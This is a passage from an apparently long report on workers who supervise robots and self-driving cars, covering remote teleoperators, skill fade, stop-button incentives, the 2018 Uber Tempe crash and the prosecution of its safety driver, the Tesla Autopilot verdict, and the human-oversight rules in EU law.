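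The operators in Manila earn about as much as a call-centre agent in the Philippines, and each of them covers many shops. Their pay is between a fifth and a quarter of the Japanese minimum wage. At a little over 1,100 yen an hour, that wage comes to about 190,000 yen a month for full-time work, or roughly $1,270 at 150 yen to the dollar. Holistic News gives the monthly minimum wage as nearly $2,400, which looks like about double the actual amount.

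Repeatedly putting on the headset may tire operators more than steering the robot does. Virtual reality can cause cybersickness, a kind of motion sickness with nausea and dizziness. Rowel Atienza, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that the sudden disconnection from one's surroundings is exhausting and could cause accidents. His concern is plausible, especially for someone who switches into virtual reality 50 times a shift, but it is an expert's opinion, not a measurement of how many operators fall ill.

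The operators are also helping to make themselves unnecessary, which gives them a reason to worry about doing the job well. Telexistence collects data from their interventions, and in June 2025 it announced that it would share the data with Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco AI company, with the stated aim of turning the manual work into "fully autonomous operations".

The operators may keep their jobs longer than that announcement suggests. Telexistence and Amazon's cloud business recently tested a newer AI model on a simulated block-picking task (Owens, 2026, *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?*). The best version succeeded 45% of the time. A version trained on recordings from the physical robot never succeeded in the simulator, which the engineers blamed partly on differences between the real robot and the simulated one. The test is weak evidence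 about when the operators' jobs might disappear, because picking up blocks in a simulator is very different from restocking a fridge.

The same project suggests how the job could change before then. Human reviewers rejected 91 of 183 recorded demonstrations, some because the operator had picked up a block of the wrong colour and others because the robot had sat idle for long stretches. Idle time is a fair reason to reject a training demonstration, but an operator who pauses during a live intervention to work out why a can keeps slipping may be supervising well. If the employer judged live work by its value as training data, operators would have a reason to hurry.

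Owens argues that performing tasks for a robot to copy and checking the recordings are both new roles that will need standards, training and a rate of pay. His publication advises treating the filming of staff as workplace monitoring and agreeing in writing who owns the footage and whether people are paid for it. Such footage is hard for remote operators to avoid, because every intervention passes through the company's computers.

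### Which skills fade

The Manila operators get plenty of practice picking up cans. A safety driver hired for years of experience may go days without steering much, and may lose skill as Bainbridge's plant operators did. Waymo's remote assistants do not normally drive the cars. Their most important skill is judging a street from camera images. A driving test does not assess this skill, and they may have to learn it from the beginning.

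As the software improves, operators lose the easy practice first. Suppose an operator handles 50 interventions a shift, of which 49 are dropped cans and one is a jammed shelf. An update then prevents 45 of the dropped cans. The jammed shelf now makes up 20% of the operator's interventions instead of 2%, and time spent on the joysticks has fallen by about nine-tenths. The operator is therefore less practised at a job that has become harder on average.

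Bainbridge's case for more training applies here, although companies may be tempted to provide less because operators step in less often. Telexistence already records its operators' sessions, and a company with such recordings could replay difficult failures to its staff as well as feeding them to its software. Trainees should also see cases in which the robot recovers on its own, since novices in the tunnel study tended to step in too soon. An hour in the shop with the robot would help a remote operator understand what the cameras don't show.

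Some of this training will be worth little outside the company. Knowing how one version of one robot behaves is useful only until the next update, which may be one reason safety drivers' prospects are limited. Training in fault diagnosis or robot maintenance would stay useful for longer, and it would prepare the supervisor for other work if the robots stopped needing interventions.

### Can the worker really stop the machine?

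Nearly every supervisor has some way to stop or correct a robot, but it may be limited or costly to use.

| Worker | Means of stopping or correcting the machine | What may get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Brake and steering wheel | Stopping may spoil the test that the driver was hired to carry out |
| Waymo remote assistant | An answer to the car's question | The car has to ask first and can reject the answer |
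| Shop-robot operator | Takeover with joysticks | Other robots may be waiting |
| Co-worker beside a robot arm | Stop button | The rest of the production line may stop too |

Money can discourage a worker from using even a perfectly good stop button. Suppose that stopping a robot costs a factory $50 in lost output, and that the failure it might prevent would cost $10,000. The factory should want a stop whenever the chance of failure is above 0.5%. The worker, however, loses $5 of a bonus for each needless stop and $100 for each failure they let through. If *p* is the chance of failure, the worker is better off stopping only when

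100*p* > 5(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 4.8%.

At a 2% chance of failure, letting the robot run costs the factory $200 on average, four times as much as stopping it. The worker expects to lose $2 by letting it run and $4.90 by stopping it, so the bonus scheme rewards them for letting it run. These sums are invented, but a production target can have the same effect without any formal penalty, because every stop makes the target harder to reach and most stops will prove needless. The worker may also fear being blamed for an accident, which is a reason to stop the robot.

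If stopping the robot had no consequences for workers, they might stop it at every doubt. Toyota's assembly plants use a compromise. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they haven't solved it by the time the car reaches a fixed point. The worker can ask for help without deciding alone whether to halt production. This works for a problem like a crooked bolt, but a worker who sees a robot arm moving towards a colleague needs a button that stops it immediately.

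Rank can also make people hesitate to intervene. When a Tesla hit a fence in July 2025, the person in the car had asked for help and a remote operator had the controls. Someone in that seat might reasonably hesitate to overrule the operator when intervention is most urgent. A contractor's employee may also hesitate if the robot belongs to the client. The simplest remedy is to let anyone stop the robot but only a named person restart it, so nobody has to work out who is senior in an emergency.

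### What gets lost between shifts

In 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that day workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak caused an explosion, and 167 people died. Most robot faults are far less dangerous, but one shift can similarly fail to tell the next about them.

Sharing calls among a group of operators shortens the wait for help but makes a developing fault harder to notice. Suppose a shop robot's gripper has started to wear out, and it drops three cans every eight-hour shift. A day supervisor who dealt with all three might suspect a fault. If each call goes to whichever operator is free, nine different people could deal with the nine drops over 24 hours, and each would see an isolated accident. Software that groups calls by robot and by cause can make the pattern visible again.

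When shifts change, the outgoing supervisor needs to explain any temporary fixes. If the day supervisor has slowed an arm down because of a loose joint, the night supervisor may see only a slow robot and restore its normal speed. The handover should cover changed settings, switched-off alarms, and robots that are calling for help more than usual. A written log helps, but as Bainbridge warned, people can record figures without taking them in. With three shifts a day, a ten-minute overlap at each change would add about 2% to the hours an employer pays for.

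### Is it better than the job it replaced?

Remote machines can take people out of serious danger. The early undersea arms were meant to do work that was killing commercial divers, and a search robot can enter a cave before a rescuer has to. A supervisor who is bored in an office is better off than a diver at risk of drowning. Restocking drinks is much less dangerous, but it is cold and repetitive, and Telexistence's customers struggle to find people in Japan to do it.

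The new work may also suit people who could not have done the old job. Astro Robotics told Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) that Filipinos can work in Japanese shops without moving to Japan, and it describes itself as a way for them to gain new skills. The company has an interest in saying so, but Outsource Accelerator agrees that the work demands more technical expertise than older outsourced jobs such as content moderation. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, sees IT firms in "a race to the bottom" for cheap labour. These views can both be true, because operators need more skill than call-centre agents but earn about the same.

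People who have lost their old job to a robot may value the job of supervising it less than outsiders expect. Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, describes such workers as now watching the machine that does their old job, although he also expects people to remain essential. They may not have disliked the old work either. In *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021) studied the views of professional and semi-professional drivers, who rejected the suggestion that driving jobs are unsatisfying. These were ordinary drivers, not safety drivers, so the study doesn't show how they would feel about supervising a car. But it does suggest asking drivers before counting the end of their job as a benefit to them.

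## Who answers when nobody stopped the failure?

After a robot hurts someone, investigators can usually identify the supervisor within minutes from the shift roster. Finding the engineer who set a braking limit, or the manager who removed a second observer, can take many months. The supervisor is therefore the easiest person to hold responsible, whether or not they deserve it.

"Responsible" can mean at least four things. Suppose a robot arm drops a crate on a passing worker's foot while its supervisor is helping another robot. The arm caused the injury, and the manager who put a walkway beneath the arm helped cause it. Someone deserves blame only if they did wrong and could have avoided it. The employer may owe the worker compensation even if nobody did wrong. The supervisor may also have to explain what they saw and did, even if the explanation clears them.

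A robot can cause harm, but it has no money to pay compensation and cannot understand being blamed. Its logs are evidence, but a person has to explain why the software worked as it did. People or firms therefore have to take the blame, pay the compensation and give the explanation, though the same one may not do all three.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

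The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car had time to stop, but the software kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
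| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers met them routinely and the company trained its drivers for them with motorised dummies.

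Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The software then braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

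The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. News reports have sometimes confused this decision with Uber's one-second delay. Fortune (2019), for example, reported that the car's automated braking was disabled to reduce "erratic behavior", which resembles Uber's reason for the delay. Uber switched off Volvo's system because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

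Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real car and a dummy on a test track. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority. The two systems could then run together.

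Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. According to streaming records, a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip.

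The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. In the takeover studies described earlier, drivers who were monitoring the road took 2.14 seconds on average, so that was enough time, but not a lot.

### What Uber had changed before the crash

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice a hazard or a lapse in attention.

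The company filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine, so managers knew that some drivers used phones at the wheel. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

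Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. The ban on phone use was part of a general policy booklet, and drivers did not have to sign it separately.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. Its contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of protection against automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

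Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, attributed complacency to Uber's managers as well as to Vasquez. In his view, they dropped the second person because the tests were going well. Managers who have seen thousands of uneventful trips may stop paying for someone to watch the driver, much as a safety driver may stop watching the road after completing a route 73 times without a crash.

### The case against Rafaela Vasquez

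The county attorney's office in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. In a March 2019 letter, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the collision video was probably misleading.

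Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the *Arizona State Law Journal*'s *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), a court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

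The lawyers disagreed about how much Uber's conduct should count. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber had sent her out without a second employee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). 12News reported that he told the court everybody bore some responsibility, including the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg.

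Uber settled with Herzberg's family, closed its testing programme in Arizona, gave the NTSB its data and rebuilt much of its safety organisation, but only the safety driver faced a criminal charge. Uber may have lost far more money than she did. Her guilty plea, however, established publicly that she had done wrong, which Uber's settlement did not do for the company.

The NTSB's ranking, in which Vasquez's inattention is the probable cause and Uber's failures only contributed, is a weak justification for this difference. The board does not assign fault or blame, and American law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. The ranking is also weak evidence about who mattered more, because Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, and probably also if Uber had found a way to keep Volvo's automatic braking active.

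Prosecutors might charge a driver and not a company for practical reasons. A video of one person looking down is easier to present to a jury than a series of decisions by engineers and managers, none of whom may have known the whole plan. Polk gave no reasons, so nobody outside her office can tell whether this influenced her. However, the difficulty of proving a case is a poor measure of how much each party was to blame.

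### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for an automated system they had limited control over, which protects the system's reputation. John Naughton, in *This morning's Observer column*, applied the idea to the Uber safety driver, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet, and the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979.

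The idea is most persuasive in the case of those operators. A light on their control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, and they reasonably concluded that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Someone who blamed them for misreading the plant would overlook the designer of the misleading light.

Vasquez had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests. She had a clear view of Herzberg, a working brake and a few seconds to use it. But she could not restore the second observer, turn on Volvo's emergency braking or remove the one-second delay. The term describes her poorly if it implies that she did nothing wrong, but it fits a process that left her as the only person with a criminal conviction.

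The term can also mislead if people apply it to every supervisor who is blamed. Anyone using it has to show that the supervisor had limited control and that others escaped blame they deserved. Otherwise, it would excuse a supervisor who had plenty of time and information but ignored a robot's call.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers commonly blame someone for an outcome only if the person knew, or was in a position to know, what was happening and had enough control to do something about it. An on-call supervisor usually fails the knowledge condition if the robot sends no call, and fails the control condition if the call arrives half a second before a collision.

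When Vasquez looked up, she had about one second left and could no longer prevent the crash, but she lacked control at that moment because of a choice she had made earlier. We treat a drunk driver the same way. He may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but he could have decided not to drive.

This reasoning can trace blame back only to things a person could choose. Streaming a television programme at the wheel is a choice. A supervisor who watches the robot for two hours but misses a failure because her mind has wandered may not have made a bad choice, since vigilance research suggests most people would eventually do the same. A manager who knows that research and still schedules the two-hour watch has made a bad choice.

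The NTSB called Vasquez's 26.5-second gaze a clear example of deliberate distraction, and it also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Both descriptions can be true, because Uber could have predicted that some drivers would turn to their phones, and each driver could still have decided not to. Uber is more to blame because the distraction was predictable, but the driver is still to blame too.

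Vasquez's lawyers disputed the account of her phone use, saying the television programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on another phone on her knee. She had earlier told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet. If she was reading work messages, Uber would deserve more blame for expecting or tolerating it, but she would still have been looking away from the road.

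In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control of a machine that acts by itself. The "tracking" condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects.

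The Uber car failed the tracking condition because a person crossing the road was a reason to slow down, and the software did not respond to it for more than four seconds. It is harder to judge whether the car met the tracing condition. Vasquez knew what her job was, but she had not designed the system or decided how many people should supervise it. The engineers knew about the braking delay, but the company had nobody whose main job was to ask what would happen if the driver was not looking when the delay began.

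This account makes it harder for a company to meet the requirement for human control just by putting someone in a seat. It is less useful for deciding how much blame each person deserves, because it concerns whether the whole arrangement was under control. Even if a court accepted that Uber's arrangement was not under control, it would still have to decide what to do about Vasquez.

### She accepted the duty

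The prosecutor's argument is a serious one. Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, which covered the software's limitations and the phone ban. Uber paid her to be the safeguard for a system that everyone involved expected to make mistakes. Herzberg had never agreed to be part of a test and depended on someone watching the road. If boredom were an excuse, every safety driver would have one, and the human backup would be weakest in the cars that seemed most reliable.

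Most of this seems right. Someone who accepts a job that protects strangers takes on a real duty, and blaming people who neglect it gives others a reason to put their phones away. A safety driver who can't manage the job can also ask for a break or refuse to drive, as long as her employer doesn't punish her for it.

The threat of blame can change only what people choose to do. It may persuade a driver to leave her phone in a locker, but it won't keep her mind on the road for eight hours. Mackworth's participants did no better when he urged them to be especially attentive. Punishing supervisors for every missed failure as if they had chosen to watch television would mostly teach them to hide lapses that their employers need to know about to prevent the next one.

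The argument from deterrence applies to companies too, perhaps more strongly. If a company expects a driver to take the blame, it has less reason to pay for a second observer or to review its recordings. A manager who restores the second observer makes every car in the fleet safer, whereas putting away a phone helps only in that driver's car. After the crash, Uber restored the second observer and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

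The *Arizona State Law Journal* article asks whether anyone could reasonably expect Vasquez to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded in time to the car's only alert, which came a fifth of a second before the impact. But her duty didn't depend on the alert, because her job was to watch and Uber had told her to find hazards herself. A remote assistant who received the same alert while handling another car's request would have a complete excuse.

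### Why the shares need not add up

Uber can deserve more blame without Vasquez deserving less. Arguments about cases like this often assume otherwise, treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided between them.

Suppose an engineer switches off a robot's collision alarm, and the robot later injures someone while its supervisor is watching television. Either the alarm or an attentive supervisor would have prevented the injury, so each person can truthfully say that nobody would have been hurt if the other had done their job. If that excused one, it would excuse both, and nobody would be to blame for an injury that either could easily have prevented. It makes more sense to hold each fully to blame for their own failure. What the engineer did should change our opinion of the supervisor only if it affected what the supervisor knew or could do.

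The same is true of the duty to explain. The engineer, the supervisor and their manager can each be obliged to explain their own decisions in full, even if the others have already explained theirs.

Compensation is different because the loss is a specific amount. If an injury costs $300,000, the injured person should receive $300,000 however many people were at fault, and a court may have to decide how much each of them pays. The resulting percentages divide the bill, but readers of court reports can mistake them for a measurement of blame.

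### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, an American jury divided liability for a fatal crash between the driver and the carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

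The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies a total of roughly $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed about $243 million in all.

The verdict contains both kinds of responsibility discussed above. Tesla owes compensation in proportion to its share of responsibility, but the jury imposed the punitive damages on Tesla alone. Tesla's total bill is therefore nearly twice the entire loss, even though the jury found the company only one-third responsible.

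Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November 2026 it was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association had argued in August that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

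The victims' side replied that the jury had enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If that is right, Tesla influenced the recklessness it now gives as the sole cause of the crash. A driver who believes a car can handle junctions is more likely to take his eyes off the road than one who knows it cannot.

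The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to build safer products, according to Curley (2026) in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. Plaintiffs' lawyers profit from large awards, and manufacturers have an interest in avoiding them.

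As a fallback, the three attorneys general want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say Florida law requires. If the court triples Tesla's $43 million, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million, but if it triples the total loss, the limit would be about $387 million and the existing award would stand.

### Whom people blame

Juries consist of ordinary people, so it matters how ordinary people assign blame when a machine and its supervisor both fail. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control, one driving and the other able to step in, and either could be a human or a machine.

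Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The team concluded that the public may underreact to faulty software in these cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could be a mistake.

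Supervision by exception produces many cases of this kind, because a failure that nobody stopped typically involves both a machine error and a missed human intervention. The Florida jury's verdict fits the same pattern, assigning one-third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver. However, those jurors heard weeks of evidence about one crash, and their large punitive award hardly suggests that they were lenient toward the manufacturer.

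In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found that people who worked with a more autonomous robot gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and their co-workers. In *Attributing Blame to Robots* (2021), Furlough, Stokes and Gillan found that people who read about errors that occurred while a human and a robot worked together blamed the robot more when it was described as autonomous.

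A robot supervised by exception is highly autonomous, so according to the workplace studies it should attract blame. But Awad's results suggest that the robot will get less blame when its supervisor also misses the failure. The two sets of results may be compatible, because the workplace researchers varied the robot's autonomy and Awad's team varied who made an error. The participants' position may also matter, since people who have just worked with a robot, unlike people reading about strangers, have a reason to prefer an explanation that clears them.

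Blaming the robot can be as unhelpful as blaming the supervisor. If a warehouse records a dropped crate as "robot error", nobody has to explain why it happened. The entry should name someone who can find out why the gripper failed and whether the supplier knew about the problem. An entry of "operator error" should likewise lead to questions about the operator's workload and authority. If a bonus scheme like the one described earlier makes a worker hesitate to stop a robot, and the robot injures a colleague, the manager who designed the scheme should also have to explain that decision.

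### The records that make blame fair

After a failure, the supervisor and the company are both likely to give accounts that favour themselves. Five kinds of record would let an outsider check whether the conditions of knowledge and control were met.

| Record | What it helps to establish | In the Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Whether the machine warned the supervisor, and when | The only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact |
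| Time available | Whether an attentive person could have acted | An attentive driver had two to four seconds |
| Information shown | What the supervisor could have known | The tablet displayed nothing that needed an answer |
| Workload | What else the supervisor had to do | One driver had the duties of two |
| Authority | Whether the supervisor could stop the machine, and at what cost | The driver could brake or steer at any time |

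Such records settled several disputes in Tempe. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. Uber supplied most of the data, which might have been a reason to doubt it, but the Volvo's modules had recorded the car's movements separately, and the NTSB found the two sets consistent. A warehouse could get a similar check if the robot's supplier and the employer kept separate logs.

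Video needs more care, because a camera can show less than a person at the scene could see. The car's dashboard recording makes the street look very dark, and Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited at the same time of night could see much better. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards the scene saw a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres) away, although he presumably knew where to look. A recording of a remote assistant's screen would be easier to interpret, because it shows what the assistant had to work with. For the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, that recording may matter more than the agent's memory.

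Other facts are missing because nobody recorded them. The camera facing Vasquez did not cover the place where her phone was, so investigators had to combine the direction of her gaze with streaming records. Uber recorded its spot-checks only when they found a violation. It caught 18 drivers using phones, but nobody can tell whether it had checked 20 drivers or 2,000. Eighteen out of 20 would mean that almost everyone did it and that the company had a problem with the job itself, while 18 out of 2,000 would make Vasquez's behaviour look unusual.

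Records of ordinary shifts are as important as records of accidents. If most supervisors miss the same simulated failure under the same workload, it is hard to blame a supervisor who missed a real one. But keeping these records can turn into constant surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong, so supervisors should be able to see the records and use them in their own defence.

The supervisor's last few seconds before a failure are easy to record because the cameras are already there. An employer should document its own decisions just as carefully, including who removed the second observer, what the change saved, and how they expected it to affect the attention of the person left in the car.

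## What do laws and standards require?

Courts examine a supervisor's conduct after an accident, while safety laws are meant to make the supervision work beforehand. Most duties under those laws fall on the company that makes or runs the robot, not on the person supervising it. Different laws govern cars, warehouse machines and medical robots, so the same arrangement could be lawful in one setting and not in another.

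### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable those people to:

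- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias when relying on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it has done
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The wording about a safe state is useful because stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a car halts in a fast lane. I find the wording about automation bias weaker, since a supervisor can be fully aware of the bias and still approve a robot's bad grip.

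Article 26 adds that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bonus scheme that penalises overseers for every needless stop would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for authority. But neither article sets a response time, a limit on the number of machines per person, or a minimum share of failures that the person must catch.

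None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

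Even then, a manufacturer can keep selling a model whose first unit reached the EU market before the deadline, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launches a hospital robot in July 2028 could therefore sell it for years without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

### Which robots Article 14 covers

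Article 14 will not apply directly to a robotaxi or a warehouse robot. The Act divides existing product laws into two lists. Its requirements apply in principle to high-risk AI in products covered by the first list, which includes medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies to products covered by the second, and the EU instead writes similar requirements into the laws for those products. Cars were on the second list from the start, and the July amendments moved machinery there too.

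A surgical robot can still fall under Article 14 if its AI is a safety component and medical device law requires an outside body to assess the robot. But the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit Article 14 in those cases.

The amendments also clarify what a safety component is. A program that detects a person and stops the arm is one. Software whose only purpose is efficiency or convenience does not perform a safety function, so the program that finds a grip on a cardboard box probably isn't a safety component. But a component also counts if its failure would endanger people or property, which might include the grip software of a robot that lifts heavy crates beside a walkway.

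The Act may apply more directly to software that manages supervisors than to the robots they supervise. Annex III includes systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. Annex III would probably cover a program like ARFA, which assigns failures to supervisors according to their estimated ability.

### The supervisory function for mobile machines

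The main EU law for warehouse robots is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives its starting date as 20 January 2027, which corrects a six-day error in the original text. The regulation excludes ordinary road vehicles and machines specially designed for military or police use.

The regulation's annex describes a form of on-call supervision for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse. It defines this "supervisory function" as remote, non-permanent supervision through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. The annex requires the function "where relevant" but does not specify exactly when that is.

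HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, points to the requirement that a supervisor be able to receive information from the machine remotely. That information must show fully and accurately what the machine is doing and where it is, and must warn of current or imminent dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The device must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is off.

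The machine must also keep its own safety functions running while it carries out a remote order. If a supervisor restarts a pallet carrier without noticing a colleague behind it, the carrier should still detect the colleague and stop. The same protection would help with mistakes like the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, but the regulation does not apply to cars.

These are sensible requirements for a call for help, and they go further than Article 14 in describing what the supervisor must see. But a manufacturer can meet them and still supply a robot that does not recognise some of its failures. The annex sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, so an employer could give one person 40 screens, each with a full and accurate view. The supervisory function applies only to mobile machines, so it does not cover a depalletising arm bolted to the floor.

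### How the two EU laws fit together

The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months before it includes any requirements copied from the AI Act. The Commission must add these requirements by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including the supervisory function |
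| 2 August 2027 | Commission's deadline for limiting AI Act duties where product law is equivalent |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for products such as medical devices; equivalent rules for machinery |

The new machinery rules must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, on human oversight, and the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The required provisions do not include Article 26, under which the organisation using a system must appoint a competent supervisor with authority and support. A manufacturer will therefore have to design the robot for effective oversight, but the warehouse that buys it may have no directly equivalent duty to appoint such a supervisor.

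That omission makes legal sense because the Machinery Regulation covers design and construction, not staffing, but it leaves the employer's side of the arrangement to general workplace law. More broadly, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says the effectiveness of the change will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

### Drivers and operators in Britain

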